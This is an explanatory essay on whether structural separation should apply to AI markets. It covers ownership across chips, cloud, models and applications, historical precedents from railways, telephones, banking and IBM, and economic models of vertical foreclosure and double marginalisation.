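# Structural separation in AI markets and the evidence from IBM's unbundling and antitrust case

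## The AI supply chain and who owns each part of it

Structural separation is a rule or order that forbids a company from owning both of two named lines of business. Governments have imposed it on railways, banks and telephone networks, usually because one company supplied something its competitors could not do without. Some writers on competition policy now want it for artificial intelligence, where a few large companies own the computing power, the AI models that run on it and the products people use. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a paper from a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, recommends it for cloud computing and includes sample text for a federal law.

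Such proposals respond to two worries that are easily confused. Market concentration is how much of a market's sales a few firms hold, and the usual complaints about it are high prices, shut-out rivals and slow innovation. Capability concentration is how few actors can direct the most powerful AI systems, whether or not they sell them. A laboratory that sold nothing could have the most capable system in the world, so evidence about prices or the number of start-ups helps only a little in answering whether splitting up ownership would prevent a few actors from controlling dangerous capabilities.

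People look to IBM for that answer because it is the best-known case of a dominant computer company that began selling software separately from hardware. In the 1960s IBM led the world market in mainframes, the large central computers that ran payrolls and bank ledgers, and the price of a machine included programs, training and engineering help. From 1969 IBM charged separately for much of this, for reasons that historians still argue over, and an independent software industry grew up afterwards. Also in 1969, the US Department of Justice sued IBM for monopolisation. It dropped the case in 1982 without having won a break-up. IBM therefore unbundled, meaning it priced and sold separately what had been one package, but it kept both its computer and software businesses throughout.

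Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, makes it an offence to monopolise a market. Courts take this to mean holding monopoly power and having gained or kept it by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. A company does not break the law just by being large, so the government has to prove both the power and the conduct.

### One request through four layers

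People usually describe the AI supply chain as a stack of four layers: chips at the bottom, then cloud computing, models, and applications. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) illustrates the stack with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, and a single request to ChatGPT helps show what each layer does.

Suppose a user pastes in a lease and asks for a summary. The user sees the application, which includes the screen, the account and the stored conversation. The application combines the request with the lease and standing instructions that OpenAI wrote, then sends the whole text to a data centre.

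There the text reaches the model, a very large mathematical function. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into numbers. The function combines these with its own fixed numbers and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again, so a 500-token summary takes roughly 500 runs.

The weights are the function's own fixed numbers, and training sets them. The developer's software repeatedly runs the model over a very large body of text, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds adjust them further with worked examples and scored answers. The finished weights are a file that somebody can copy. Inference means running the finished model.

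Both stages need compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, but in very different amounts. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given time, uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Answering one question about a lease uses a small group of chips for a few seconds, and the total bill for inference rises with the number of users.

Whoever has the weights and enough compute can run the model, with or without the developer's permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests and get replies. Other developers publish their weights, including Meta with its Llama models and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, though Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Meta's licence still restricts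 the heaviest users. A company that builds an application on a closed model has no copy of the weights to run if it loses access. Windsurf, a start-up with a popular coding tool, was in that position when Anthropic cut off its access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf.

The data centre belongs to the cloud layer. Cloud companies own buildings full of machines and rent out the machines by the hour or under long contracts. OpenAI trained its models largely in Microsoft's data centres, on Nvidia chips, so the lease summary depends on at least three companies. It also depends on a fourth, TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that Nvidia pays to make the chips it designs.

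### How concentrated each layer is

Chips are the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, put Nvidia's share of AI chips at 80% to 92%, depending on the segment. The 92% figure seems to come from a count of PC graphics boards in early 2025, so the other estimate they cite, 80% to 90% of training chips, is the better guide. Nvidia's software also makes it hard to switch. Most AI researchers write their code for CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools and libraries for its own chips, and they would have to rewrite much of that code to use another company's chips. The main alternatives are Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, and both companies are among the three largest cloud providers.

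According to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% from a year earlier. Amazon took 26% of that spending, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share slipped from 62% to 61% over the year, as Amazon lost three points and Google gained three. Newcomers had smaller shares, with SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in 2026, at 3%, Anthropic at 2% and OpenAI at about 1%. Anthropic rents much of its compute, so Synergy probably counts paid access to its models as a cloud service.

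All these are shares of sales to outside customers. They exclude the machines Google uses to train its Gemini models and those Meta uses to run its own services, because those machines bring in no cloud revenue. Cloud shares are therefore a poor guide to who could train a frontier model.

At the model layer, Ramzanali and Rajan cite an analysis by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. According to the analysis, Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on API access in 2025, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023. The figures exclude consumer subscriptions, where ChatGPT is strong, but the top three companies also offer the strongest models sold to the public in late 2026, followed by xAI, Meta and several Chinese developers.

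Küsters and Kullas feared in 2024 that one firm would take the whole model market, but they now think it is notably more competitive than they expected. Ramzanali and Rajan are more pessimistic. They describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which each new leader enjoys a monopolist's gains for the months after a big release, and they think small leads can become lasting ones. The swing from OpenAI to Anthropic within two years fits either account. It has little bearing on capability concentration, because only three companies can direct a frontier model, however hard they compete for customers.

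### Who owns what

Eight companies hold most of the important positions in the stack. As of early December 2026 they stand as follows.

| Company | Chips | Cloud and data centres | Models | Applications | Reach through stakes and contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | 16% of cloud sales | Gemini | Search, Gemini app | 13.4% of Anthropic; supplies its compute until 2033 |
| Microsoft | Own designs | 19% of cloud sales | In-house models | Copilot, Office | Shares in OpenAI and a licence to its models until 2032; shares in Anthropic |
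| Amazon | Trainium | 26% of cloud sales | Nova | Alexa, online shop | 14.6% of Anthropic, about 5% of OpenAI; supplies compute to both |
| Meta | Own designs, for itself | Data centres for its own use | Llama | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Rents extra compute |
| OpenAI | Designs under way with partners | About 1% of cloud sales; rents most compute | GPT | ChatGPT, Codex | Compute from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Google and CoreWeave; stakes in start-ups |
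| Anthropic | Rents | 2% of cloud sales; rents most compute | Claude | Claude app, Claude Code | Compute from Google and Amazon |
| SpaceX with xAI | Buys, mainly from Nvidia | 3% of cloud sales; own data centres | Grok | Grok app, X | Sells compute to outside customers |
| Nvidia | 80–90% of AI training chips | Little of its own | Open models (Nemotron) | Developer tools | Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Intel |

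Google, Microsoft and Amazon are active in all four layers. This is vertical integration, in which one company owns several layers of the same supply chain. Among them, only Google has one of the three leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic began with models, later added applications, and rent most of their compute. A developer can evidently build a leading model without owning a cloud business if someone will finance the rented compute.

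Anthropic's financiers are largely the same companies that rent it computing capacity. Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $33 billion, counting a purchase at the company's stock market flotation on 19 November 2026. These figures come from Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, which draws on the final prospectus. Anthropic has in turn promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, however much capacity it uses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments to all suppliers at roughly $800 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that $42 billion of notes from the chip designer Broadcom also help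 Anthropic pay for its chips.

Cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who bought Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, up from 11% in 2023, and the cloud company keeps a fee on each sale. Anthropic told investors that these three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It also warned that they might put their own need for compute first and might learn things about Anthropic that help their rival models. Such warnings are standard in a prospectus and do not show that any cloud provider has done this, but they do show how one could.

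Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are non-voting, and the company's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. The non-voting shares become ordinary voting stock once their holder sells them, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all, though a cap in the terms currently prevents this. The commentator Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, speculates that the large technology companies stop short of control only because controlling stakes would alarm regulators. A separation rule based only on voting control would not cover these holdings, but one that counted any large shareholding would.

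Nvidia has invested even more widely. It put $30 billion into OpenAI in the February 2026 funding round (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026) and later $10 billion into Anthropic. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia owns part of SpaceX and of the chipmaker Intel. That month, Nvidia also cut a financial backstop for OpenAI from $250 billion to under $120 billion. Nvidia now has investments in at least three developers that compete with one another and need its chips. It has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and the Department of Justice is looking into the deal (Bologa, *AI Antitrust*, 2026).

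Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI shows how far a contract can substitute for ownership. For years Microsoft had nearly exclusive rights to host OpenAI's models, and it considered suing when OpenAI signed a large deal with Amazon in February 2026. An amended agreement in April lets OpenAI sell through any cloud, while Microsoft remains its "primary cloud partner", receives a capped share of its revenue until 2030 and is still a major shareholder. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Microsoft has also begun to build its own frontier models, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

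Amazon invested $15 billion in OpenAI in February and promised $35 billion more if OpenAI went public or made a major technical breakthrough. OpenAI had done neither by the end of July, but Amazon paid the rest anyway. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese-language report relaying the *Financial Times*, puts the resulting stake at about 5%. Amazon now owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three leading model developers, and rents compute to both while selling a competing model.

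## Kinds of separation, from separate prices to separate owners

Governments that object to arrangements like Amazon's can choose among remedies that differ greatly in how much they take away from the company. The table lists six, from mildest to most severe, for an imaginary railway that owns a coal mine and also carries coal for other mine owners.

| Measure | What the railway must do | What it may still do |
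|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Keep separate books for the railway and the mine, and divide shared costs by a fixed method | Own both, sell delivered coal at a single price, give its own mine the best wagons |
| Separate prices (unbundling) | Quote one price for coal and another for carriage, and sell either alone | Own both, choose the prices, give its own mine better service |
| Neutrality and interoperability duties | Carry every mine's coal on equal terms, and let other railways' wagons run on its track | Own both, and compete with the mines it serves |
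| Separate subsidiary | Put the mine in a company with its own managers, staff and equipment, and deal with it as with a stranger | Own that company and keep its profits |
| Ban on a line of business | Stay out of coal mining | Run as large a railway as it likes, and sign contracts with mine owners |
| Divestiture | Sell or spin off the mine it has | Run as large a railway as it likes, and buy another mine later unless a ban forbids it |

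Only the ban and the divestiture rule out common ownership, so only they are structural separation in the strict sense. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, uses the term more loosely and counts a compulsory separate subsidiary as partial separation. But the owner of a subsidiary still gains whenever the subsidiary does, which the looser usage obscures.

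Governments often combine these measures. Most of the separations Khan studied came with a duty of equal treatment, because a ban on owning mines removes one motive for favouring a particular mine but does not outlaw favouritism.

### Railways and coal

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 imposed a neutrality rule on American railways. It required reasonable rates and equal treatment of customers, but it let railways go on owning mines. By 1900 a handful of railways controlled the market for anthracite, or hard coal, and six firms owned 90% of the reserves. The railways would not supply independent mine owners with enough wagons to get their coal to market. This kind of discrimination is hard to prove because a railway can always say it was short of wagons that month.

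Congress responded with the commodities clause of the Hepburn Act of 1906. From May 1908 no railway could carry across state lines any goods that it had "manufactured, mined, or produced", or in which it had "any interest direct or indirect". Timber and supplies for the railway's own use were exempt. A railway could still own a mine under the clause, but it could not carry the mine's output across state lines. Where the mine had no other way to reach its customers, this had much the same effect as a ban on ownership.

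The railways soon found a way round it. In 1909 the Supreme Court decided that a railway could carry coal it had mined if it sold the coal before loading it, and could carry the coal of a separate company in which it held shares. Railways therefore sold their coal to companies they had set up. In 1911, 1915 and 1920 the Court struck down arrangements in which the railway and the coal company in practice operated as one. In the 1915 case the railway's vice president was also president of the coal company, and the two firms shared directors and an office building.

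Later cases do not support Khan's conclusion that by the 1920s the law treated any unity of control as a violation. In 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a holding company could own both a railway and the manufacturers whose goods the railway carried, provided the company did not use its power over the railway. The government tried to overturn that ruling in *United States v. South Buffalo Ry. Co.* (1948). Bethlehem Steel's holding company owned nearly all the shares of a small railway that earned about 70% of its revenue from Bethlehem's steel plant. The government lost five to four, although the majority admitted that it might not have approved the 1936 doctrine if the question had been new. Justice Rutledge, dissenting, thought the railway plainly had an interest in the steel because the profits of both businesses went to the same treasury.

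Congress dropped the clause in 1995, when it abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission. *Eliminated Functions and Provisions* lists it among the rules dropped at the same time.

### Telephone companies and computing

Telephone regulation moved in the opposite direction, toward weaker separation. By the 1960s independent companies were selling data processing over telephone lines, and the telephone companies wanted to enter the business. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed this only through a subsidiary with its own books, officers, staff and equipment. The subsidiary could not use the telephone company's name, and the telephone company could not promote the subsidiary's services. One commissioner wanted an outright ban. The policy did not apply to the Bell System, the largest telephone group, because the FCC interpreted an earlier consent decree as barring Bell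 from computing altogether.

The FCC had distinguished carrying data from processing it, but services soon appeared that did both. In 1980 it instead distinguished "basic" transmission from "enhanced" services such as email and voice mail, and required only AT&T and GTE, the two dominant companies, to set up separate subsidiaries. Other telephone companies could run both businesses together as long as they offered basic service separately, which is a form of unbundling.

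In 1986 the FCC decided that the subsidiaries harmed the public by reducing efficiency and innovation too much, and let the largest companies give them up too. In exchange, the companies had to open their networks on equal terms and keep special accounts, which were meant to stop them from passing their computing costs to telephone customers through higher regulated rates. Accounts are a weak safeguard against this, because the same cables, buildings and engineers serve both businesses, and dividing their cost is partly a matter of judgement. A federal appeals court twice rejected the change, finding that the FCC had not justified it, but interim permissions kept much of it in effect until Congress rewrote the law in 1996.

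### Banks and securities firms

Four sections of the Banking Act of 1933, usually known as the Glass-Steagall Act, separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which issue and trade securities. They banned new combinations of the two and required existing ones to split. A Senate investigation had found that commercial banks used affiliated firms to unload securities on their own depositors. Under the Act, banks could not affiliate with a firm "engaged principally" in securities or share directors with one, and securities firms could not accept deposits.

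The ban meant that a firm already in both businesses had to break up. J.P. Morgan & Co. kept the commercial bank, and some of its partners and employees left to found Morgan Stanley. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* (2016), the law didn't limit the size of either firm, and the two could still do between them everything the old firm had done. For example, a bank could make a loan and sell it to a securities firm.

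The separation between commercial and investment banking weakened through the phrase "engaged principally", which Congress had not defined. In 1986 the Federal Reserve decided that a bank's sister company could earn up to 5% of its revenue from the forbidden kinds of securities. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996. Because the limit was a share of revenue, a company could do more of the forbidden business if it also traded heavily in government bonds, which the Act allowed. *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers* (Kwan, 1997) reports that 40 banking groups had such companies by early 1997, and that two of them had been among the ten largest underwriters of corporate bonds in the first half of 1996. Kwan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, took their success as an argument for repeal.

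Congress repealed the restrictions on affiliation in 1999. A single firm still may not both take deposits and deal in most securities, so American banks now operate under something close to a separate-subsidiary rule.

### Why governments separated businesses

Khan finds six recurring justifications for these laws, two of which mainly concern prices and rivalry. The first is conflict of interest, which arises because a company that supplies its own competitors can gain by supplying them badly. Lawmakers considered the motive and the means enough of a threat to act without proof that a particular company had done so. The second is the use of profits from a protected market to enter new ones. The FCC feared that telephone companies would overcharge callers who had no alternative and use the money to undersell independent data processors.

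Khan concedes that the argument about protected profits fits today's technology companies less well, because no regulator sets their prices. Preventing such a company from using an old monopoly's profits to finance new ventures might also require a different split from the one that removes its conflicts of interest. For example, a rule that separated Google's cloud business from its models would remove one conflict of interest, but if Gemini stayed with the search engine, advertising profits could still pay for it.

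Two other justifications for separation concern power itself. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 kept groups that owned several banks out of most other business. Congress passed it partly because it feared what would happen if the same few people controlled both credit and the companies that needed it. Khan adds that such people could use their economic position to gain political influence.

The remaining concern about power is diversity, the range of voices and products that reach the public. The FCC acted on it in 1970, after independent producers' share of prime-time network programmes had fallen from 33% in 1957 to 4% in 1968. It barred the three national television networks from taking a financial interest in independent producers' programmes and from selling their own programmes on to other stations. Khan considers the rule a success because the number of independent stations rose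 from 65 to 340 between 1970 and 1990. But cable and satellite television also spread in those years, and we can't tell from the station count how much of the rise was due to the rule. The FCC abandoned the rule in 1995.

Resilience is partly an economic concern and partly a political one. The FCC wanted telephone companies to keep their spare capacity for breakdowns rather than use it for computing. Critics of banks that traded oil asked who would pay if a bank caused a spill.

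The last justification is that a ban is easier to administer than a rule about conduct. The FCC doubted that it could detect subtle favouritism, and with a ban officials do not need to try. The commodities clause weakens this argument, because the Supreme Court had to consider what counted as a forbidden interest in at least six cases between 1909 and 1948, and the railways benefited from its rulings.

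The concern about concentrated power is the closest of the six to the worry about capability concentration. The two still match only loosely, because a law can limit how many kinds of business a firm may enter without limiting how powerful it becomes in one of them.

### Where IBM stands

IBM has undergone two of these kinds of separation. A 1956 consent decree, a court-approved settlement that binds a company without a finding of guilt, required it to sell data-processing services through a separate subsidiary and treat that subsidiary like any independent competitor. In 1969, after the government had filed its monopoly case, IBM began to price much of its software and support separately. The government sought divestiture in that case but never obtained it.

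IBM's history is therefore direct evidence about unbundling and only indirect evidence about structural separation. Ramzanali does not address this difference. The paper supports structural separation by repeating a claim that antitrust cases seeking to separate IBM, AT&T and Microsoft helped innovation in computing. The IBM case did not lead to separation, so the claim about IBM can only concern the effects of being sued.

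### Two hard cases

These kinds of separation would affect Amazon's cloud business differently. It sells access to Anthropic's Claude alongside Amazon's own competing Nova models. Unbundling would change little, since customers can already pay for one without the other. A neutrality rule would require Amazon to offer Claude on the same terms as Nova, and a ban on owning a model business would make Amazon give up Nova.

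Whether Amazon could then keep selling Claude depends on how the law defines the forbidden business. If the law forbids only developing models, Amazon could continue, because it would just be reselling another company's model. Ramzanali's sample bill is broader and covers any business that "develops, sells or otherwise makes available" an AI model. Under that wording, Amazon could rent machines to Anthropic, but Anthropic would have to sell Claude itself.

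The broad wording addresses a real problem, because a cloud company with no model of its own might still push whichever model paid it the highest fee. But Anthropic gets about 44% of its revenue through cloud companies, and some of the customers who buy that way might not follow it elsewhere. A narrower ban with a neutrality rule would address that problem with less harm to the developers that separation is supposed to help.

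The other test case is a developer that rents all its compute from a shareholder. Anthropic comes close, since Amazon and Google are both its suppliers and its shareholders. Whether a separation rule would apply depends on when a shareholding counts as ownership. The sample bill presumes control at 25% of a company's stock, profits, assets or board seats. Amazon has 14.6% of Anthropic and would have 23.6% if it converted all its notes, which is still below that threshold.

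The bill also forbids a "beneficial interest", which it defines as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. Amazon would probably fall under that definition, because a supplier on this scale has to know how much capacity Anthropic plans to use. So would a cloud company that owned no shares in a model developer but had it as a large customer. Read literally, the bill could forbid ordinary supply contracts between cloud companies and the customers that separation is meant to leave them. The commodities clause had the opposite problem, because the courts read it so narrowly that it did not cover common ownership.

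Selling the shares would not end the dependence either, because Anthropic would still owe Amazon at least $110 billion under a contract that runs to 2036. Similarly, the Supreme Court recognised in its 1920 railway case that a railway could get by exclusive contract what the law forbade it to get by ownership. Neutrality rules deal with contracts more directly. The sample bill's neutrality section would stop a cloud company from giving scarce capacity first to developers it has invested in, and would prohibit discounts in return for promises to spend. Those duties might affect a developer in Anthropic's position more than a ban on the shareholding would.

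## The economics of separating a supplier from its customers' market

The lawmakers who separated railways from mines assumed that a supplier gains by mistreating customers who compete with it. In the 1960s and 1970s, economists of the Chicago School, who distrusted most antitrust intervention, argued that the supplier usually gains nothing. If they were right, a law that separates cloud companies from models, or models from applications, would remove an incentive that seldom exists and could raise prices or make products worse.

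### Why a monopolist might welcome a better rival

Suppose one firm owns the only model suitable for a kind of application and also sells an application of its own. Each buyer wants one application and would pay 100 for the firm's or 110 for a rival's, and production costs nothing. If the firm refuses to supply the rival, it sells its own application for 100. If it supplies the rival, it can charge up to 110 per sale for access, because the rival can collect 110 from the buyer. Excluding the better application would therefore cost the firm up to 10 on every sale.

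Under the single monopoly profit argument, a firm that monopolises an input gains nothing by taking over the next market, because it can already collect all the monopoly profit available from the final product through the input's price. Farrell and Weiser (2003), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, apply the same reasoning to products that people buy together, such as a games console and its games. If a console maker drove out independent game makers and the poorer choice of games made the console worth $30 less to each buyer, the maker would have to cut its price by $30. It would be worse off unless it earned more than $30 per buyer from its own games. Some suppliers leave their customers' market by choice. Palm, which made handheld organisers, decided in 2002 to put its operating system into a separate company, apparently to reassure the rival device makers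 that licensed it.

The survey *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration* (Riordan, 2005) shows that the argument requires more than a monopoly supplier. The supplier must be free to set its price, and to add a fixed fee if its customers have market power of their own. Each unit of the final product must use a fixed amount of the input. The supplier must also be able to make take-it-or-leave-it offers, which is hard to believe when it has only a few large customers.

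Riordan describes a test on American railways. On some routes one railway controlled the line from A to B but faced competitors from B to C. Shippers sending goods from A to C did better where more railways competed from B to C. That competition would have made no difference to them if the monopolist could take the whole monopoly profit on its own stretch. Either rate regulation stopped it from charging the full amount, or the other railways had enough bargaining power to keep some of the profit.

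### When exclusion pays

If a regulator caps the access price in the first example at 30, the firm earns 30 by supplying the rival and 100 by shutting it out. It can't make up the difference by competing on price, because buyers will choose its application only if it costs at least 10 less than the rival's, and the rival can profitably sell at any price above 30. Exclusion leaves buyers paying 100 for the worse application, when under the cap they would otherwise pay about 40 for the better one.

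William Baxter built a general theory on this exception. He ran the Justice Department's antitrust division when it agreed to break up AT&T and dropped the IBM case in January 1982. Joskow and Noll's *The Bell Doctrine* explains his reasoning that a monopolist whose price is regulated has the motive and the opportunity to monopolise neighbouring markets that need its service. Baxter's remedy was to "quarantine" the regulated business under separate owners, because he thought rules on equal access would not work.

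Baxter's argument does not currently apply to AI companies because their prices are unregulated. Joskow and Noll saw the same difficulty in applying it to industries whose price controls had since been removed. But a neutrality rule that also fixed the price of access to a model would create the motive Baxter described, and officials would then have to watch for every other way of putting a customer at a disadvantage.

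A supplier may also buy one of its customers to make its promise not to give secret discounts believable. When a supplier sells access to several application companies, each may agree to pay a large fixed fee if all face the same high unit price. Once all but one have signed, the supplier gains by secretly offering the last one a lower unit price for a bigger fee, since that company can then undercut the others. The others foresee this and refuse the terms, which keeps prices down. If the supplier owns one of the application companies, a secret discount to a competitor hurts its own business, so its promise becomes believable and prices rise. Laboratory experiments that Riordan reviews partially supported this theory. However, a study of cement and ready-mixed concrete found that concrete prices tended to fall as local markets became more integrated.

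A supplier may also shut out a customer now to protect itself later. Fumagalli and Motta (2019), in *Dynamic Vertical Foreclosure*, study an integrated monopolist that faces a more efficient rival application this year and a more efficient rival supplier next year. A slight change to the first example shows how this works. Suppose the firm charges 105 for access this year, leaving the rival 5. Next year another company offers an equally good model. If the rival application has survived, competition between the two models pushes the access price to zero, the better application wins the buyers, and the firm earns nothing. If the firm instead refused access this year and the rival went out of business, the new model would have no independent application to supply, and the firm would earn 100 in each year. Exclusion therefore costs the firm 5 this year and gains it 100 next year.

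This works only if the rival needed this year's profits to survive and could not easily come back. Fumagalli and Motta also find that exclusion is harder when the same newcomer enters both markets, because entering one makes entering the other more profitable. For AI, the theory is a reason to watch applications that have won many users and could take them to a new model developer.

Outright refusal is visible, as it was when Anthropic cut off Windsurf. A supplier can also give its rivals slower responses, lower usage limits or later access to new features. Economides (1998), in *The incentive for non-price discrimination by an input monopolist*, shows that such treatment can be profitable even if the supplier's own business has higher costs than its rivals. Suppose buyers purchase 100 − P units at a price of P, the supplier charges 30 a unit for access, there are no other costs, and the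 supplier has one rival with an identical product. When the two compete by choosing how much to sell, the supplier sells about 43 units and the rival 13, at a price of about 43. The supplier earns about 2,280, including access fees. If poor service adds 20 to the rival's cost per unit, the rival stops selling, the price rises to 50 and the supplier earns 2,500. It loses 400 in access fees but gains about 620 on its own sales.

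The firm in this example could get the same result openly by raising the access price to 50. Hidden degradation therefore matters most where a rule, a contract or fear of bad publicity keeps the firm from raising the price. Economides takes the access price as given, and notes that other economists, who modelled local telephone companies entering the long-distance market, reached the opposite conclusion.

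Degradation is hard to prove. For example, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers complained that its predecessor had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved compute to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson (2026) points out in *The Inference Bottleneck* that a capacity shortage or a change in users' tasks could produce the same complaints.

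### What separation can cost

Despite these dangers, there is an old argument for letting a supplier and its customer merge, which is that merging avoids double marginalisation, the higher final price that results when two separate firms with market power each add a markup. With the same buyers and an input that costs 20 a unit to make, an integrated firm chooses the quantity Q that maximises (100 − Q − 20) × Q. It sells 40 units at 60 and earns 1,600.

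If the company is split into two monopolies, an application company that pays W for each unit of input maximizes its profit by selling (100 − W)/2 units. The supplier anticipates this and sets W to maximize its own profit, (W − 20) × (100 − W)/2, which gives W = 60. The application company adds its own markup and sells 20 units at 80. The supplier earns 800 and the application company 400, which is 400 less in total than before the split. Buyers lose 600, because the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay falls from 800 to 200.

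If many equally good application companies compete, none of them can add a markup. The supplier charges them 60, they resell at 60, and the supplier sells 40 units and earns 1,600, as the integrated firm did. Separation then doesn't raise prices, but it doesn't lower them either, because the supplier still has its monopoly.

Two separate monopolies can also avoid a double markup by contract. If the supplier charges 20 a unit plus a fixed fee, the application company maximizes its profit by selling 40 units at 60, and the fee divides the profit between them. Riordan notes that such contracts work badly when the supplier does not know how much its customer could sell, and that they give both sides weak incentives to improve quality. The evidence he collects is mixed. Cable television companies that owned channels sold more subscriptions, as the theory predicts, but a study of yoghurt makers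 and supermarkets found no sign of a double markup.

Separation can also make products worse. Farrell and Weiser observe that independent companies working through a fixed interface find it hard to make improvements that require changing the interface. For example, a chip designer decides, years before the chip reaches a data centre, how much memory to put beside the processor and how fast the chips can exchange data. A model developer decides how large to make the model and how to divide it among the chips. Google makes both sets of decisions for its TPUs and Gemini and can change one to suit the other.

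Separate companies could share their plans, but each would be taking a risk. A chip designer that added circuits useful to only one developer would have spent the money before the developer paid, and the developer could then demand a lower price, a problem economists call hold-up. An integrated firm avoids this problem and also takes into account the whole gain when a better chip improves its model. Integration persists even where licensing ought to make it unnecessary. Lee (2018), in *Innovation and the Firm*, argues that it pervades patent-rich industries, including information technology.

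The loss would still be smaller than the comparison with Google suggests, because long contracts can provide many of the benefits of ownership. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Google and Amazon, which both own shares in Anthropic but do not control it.

### Two models of AI markets

Besanson formally models foreclosure, the practice by which an integrated company shuts out or handicaps rivals that depend on its input. In this setup, one company supplies an AI model to several identical application developers and also competes with them. Each developer pays a flat fee for access. Consumers choose among the applications by quality and price, and an application's quality depends partly on the service its developer gets from the model company and partly on the developer's own effort. The company chooses the quality of service it gives itself and the quality it gives the others.

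It favours itself when

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q.

The left side is what the company gains by widening the gap in service, where α is how much an application's quality depends on the model service, m is the company's profit margin on its own application, S is that application's market share and s is the share of each rival. The right side is the access revenue the company puts at risk, where p is the access fee, ρ is the chance that a given rival is in the market, η is how sharply that chance responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality rivals now get. Favouritism is therefore most profitable for a company with a profitable application of its own, low access fees and rivals that cannot easily leave. It also gives developers who get poor service less reason to improve their own products.

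Besanson's model has one supplier, whereas application companies in 2026 can choose among at least three strong ones. Besanson accounts for possible switching in η, so easy switching makes favouritism less likely. The condition for favouritism also holds the access fee fixed, so it does not show how far a company would raise the fee instead, as the Chicago economists would expect.

Besanson estimates the gap in service quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and close to zero for Anthropic's consumer business, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from the customers it would be harming. The figures for Google and OpenAI do not follow from the model. With the values Besanson lists for Google, the formula cannot give a gap above about 0.05 at any market share. The estimate that better service rules would be worth tens of billions of dollars a year depends on these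 gaps and on assumed losses per user, so it is weak. The list of conditions that make favouritism profitable does not depend on these numbers.

Besanson recommends conduct rules, including equal service for rivals and audits to check it, and calls structural separation a last resort because it "destroys economies of scope", the savings from running two businesses on the same equipment. The model has a term for those savings, but Besanson sets it to zero, so the calculations don't measure this loss, and ranking conduct rules above separation is a judgement.

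An extension of Besanson's economic model covers companies that withhold their strongest AI model from most customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave about a dozen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws. Besanson finds that the advantage from withholding a model lasts as long as the company withholds it, and accepts that safety may justify doing so. A ban on owning applications would remove one commercial motive for withholding such a model, but the developer would still decide who could use it.

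*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to users when a model developer merges with the company that builds an application on its model. In the first of two periods, only one developer offers a model. It sets a fee and decides how much to disclose about the model. Disclosing more makes the model easier for the application company to adapt, but also helps that company adapt a competitor's model later. In the second period a competing model arrives, and the application company can switch. Experience with the first model makes it cheaper to keep adapting that model, and the paper calls the strength of this effect k.

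The merged firm pays no internal fee, so it puts more effort into the application from the start. But Xu and colleagues assume it uses only its own model, even if the newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt. They find merging raises profit, consumer benefit and total welfare when learning is strong, and can lower all three when learning is weak.

In the paper's illustrative example, with no learning, the independent application's quality is about 3 in the first period and 14 in the second, after it switches. The merged firm's application stays at about 6 in both periods. The merger raises total welfare once k exceeds roughly 0.18, and k can reach about 0.27 here.

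In this economic model, the harm comes from using one AI model exclusively. If the merged firm can run part of its business on the competitor's AI model, any loss from the merger shrinks. Microsoft already does something like this by letting Copilot customers choose Claude. A duty to keep rival models available might therefore bring much of the benefit of separation without breaking up the firm.

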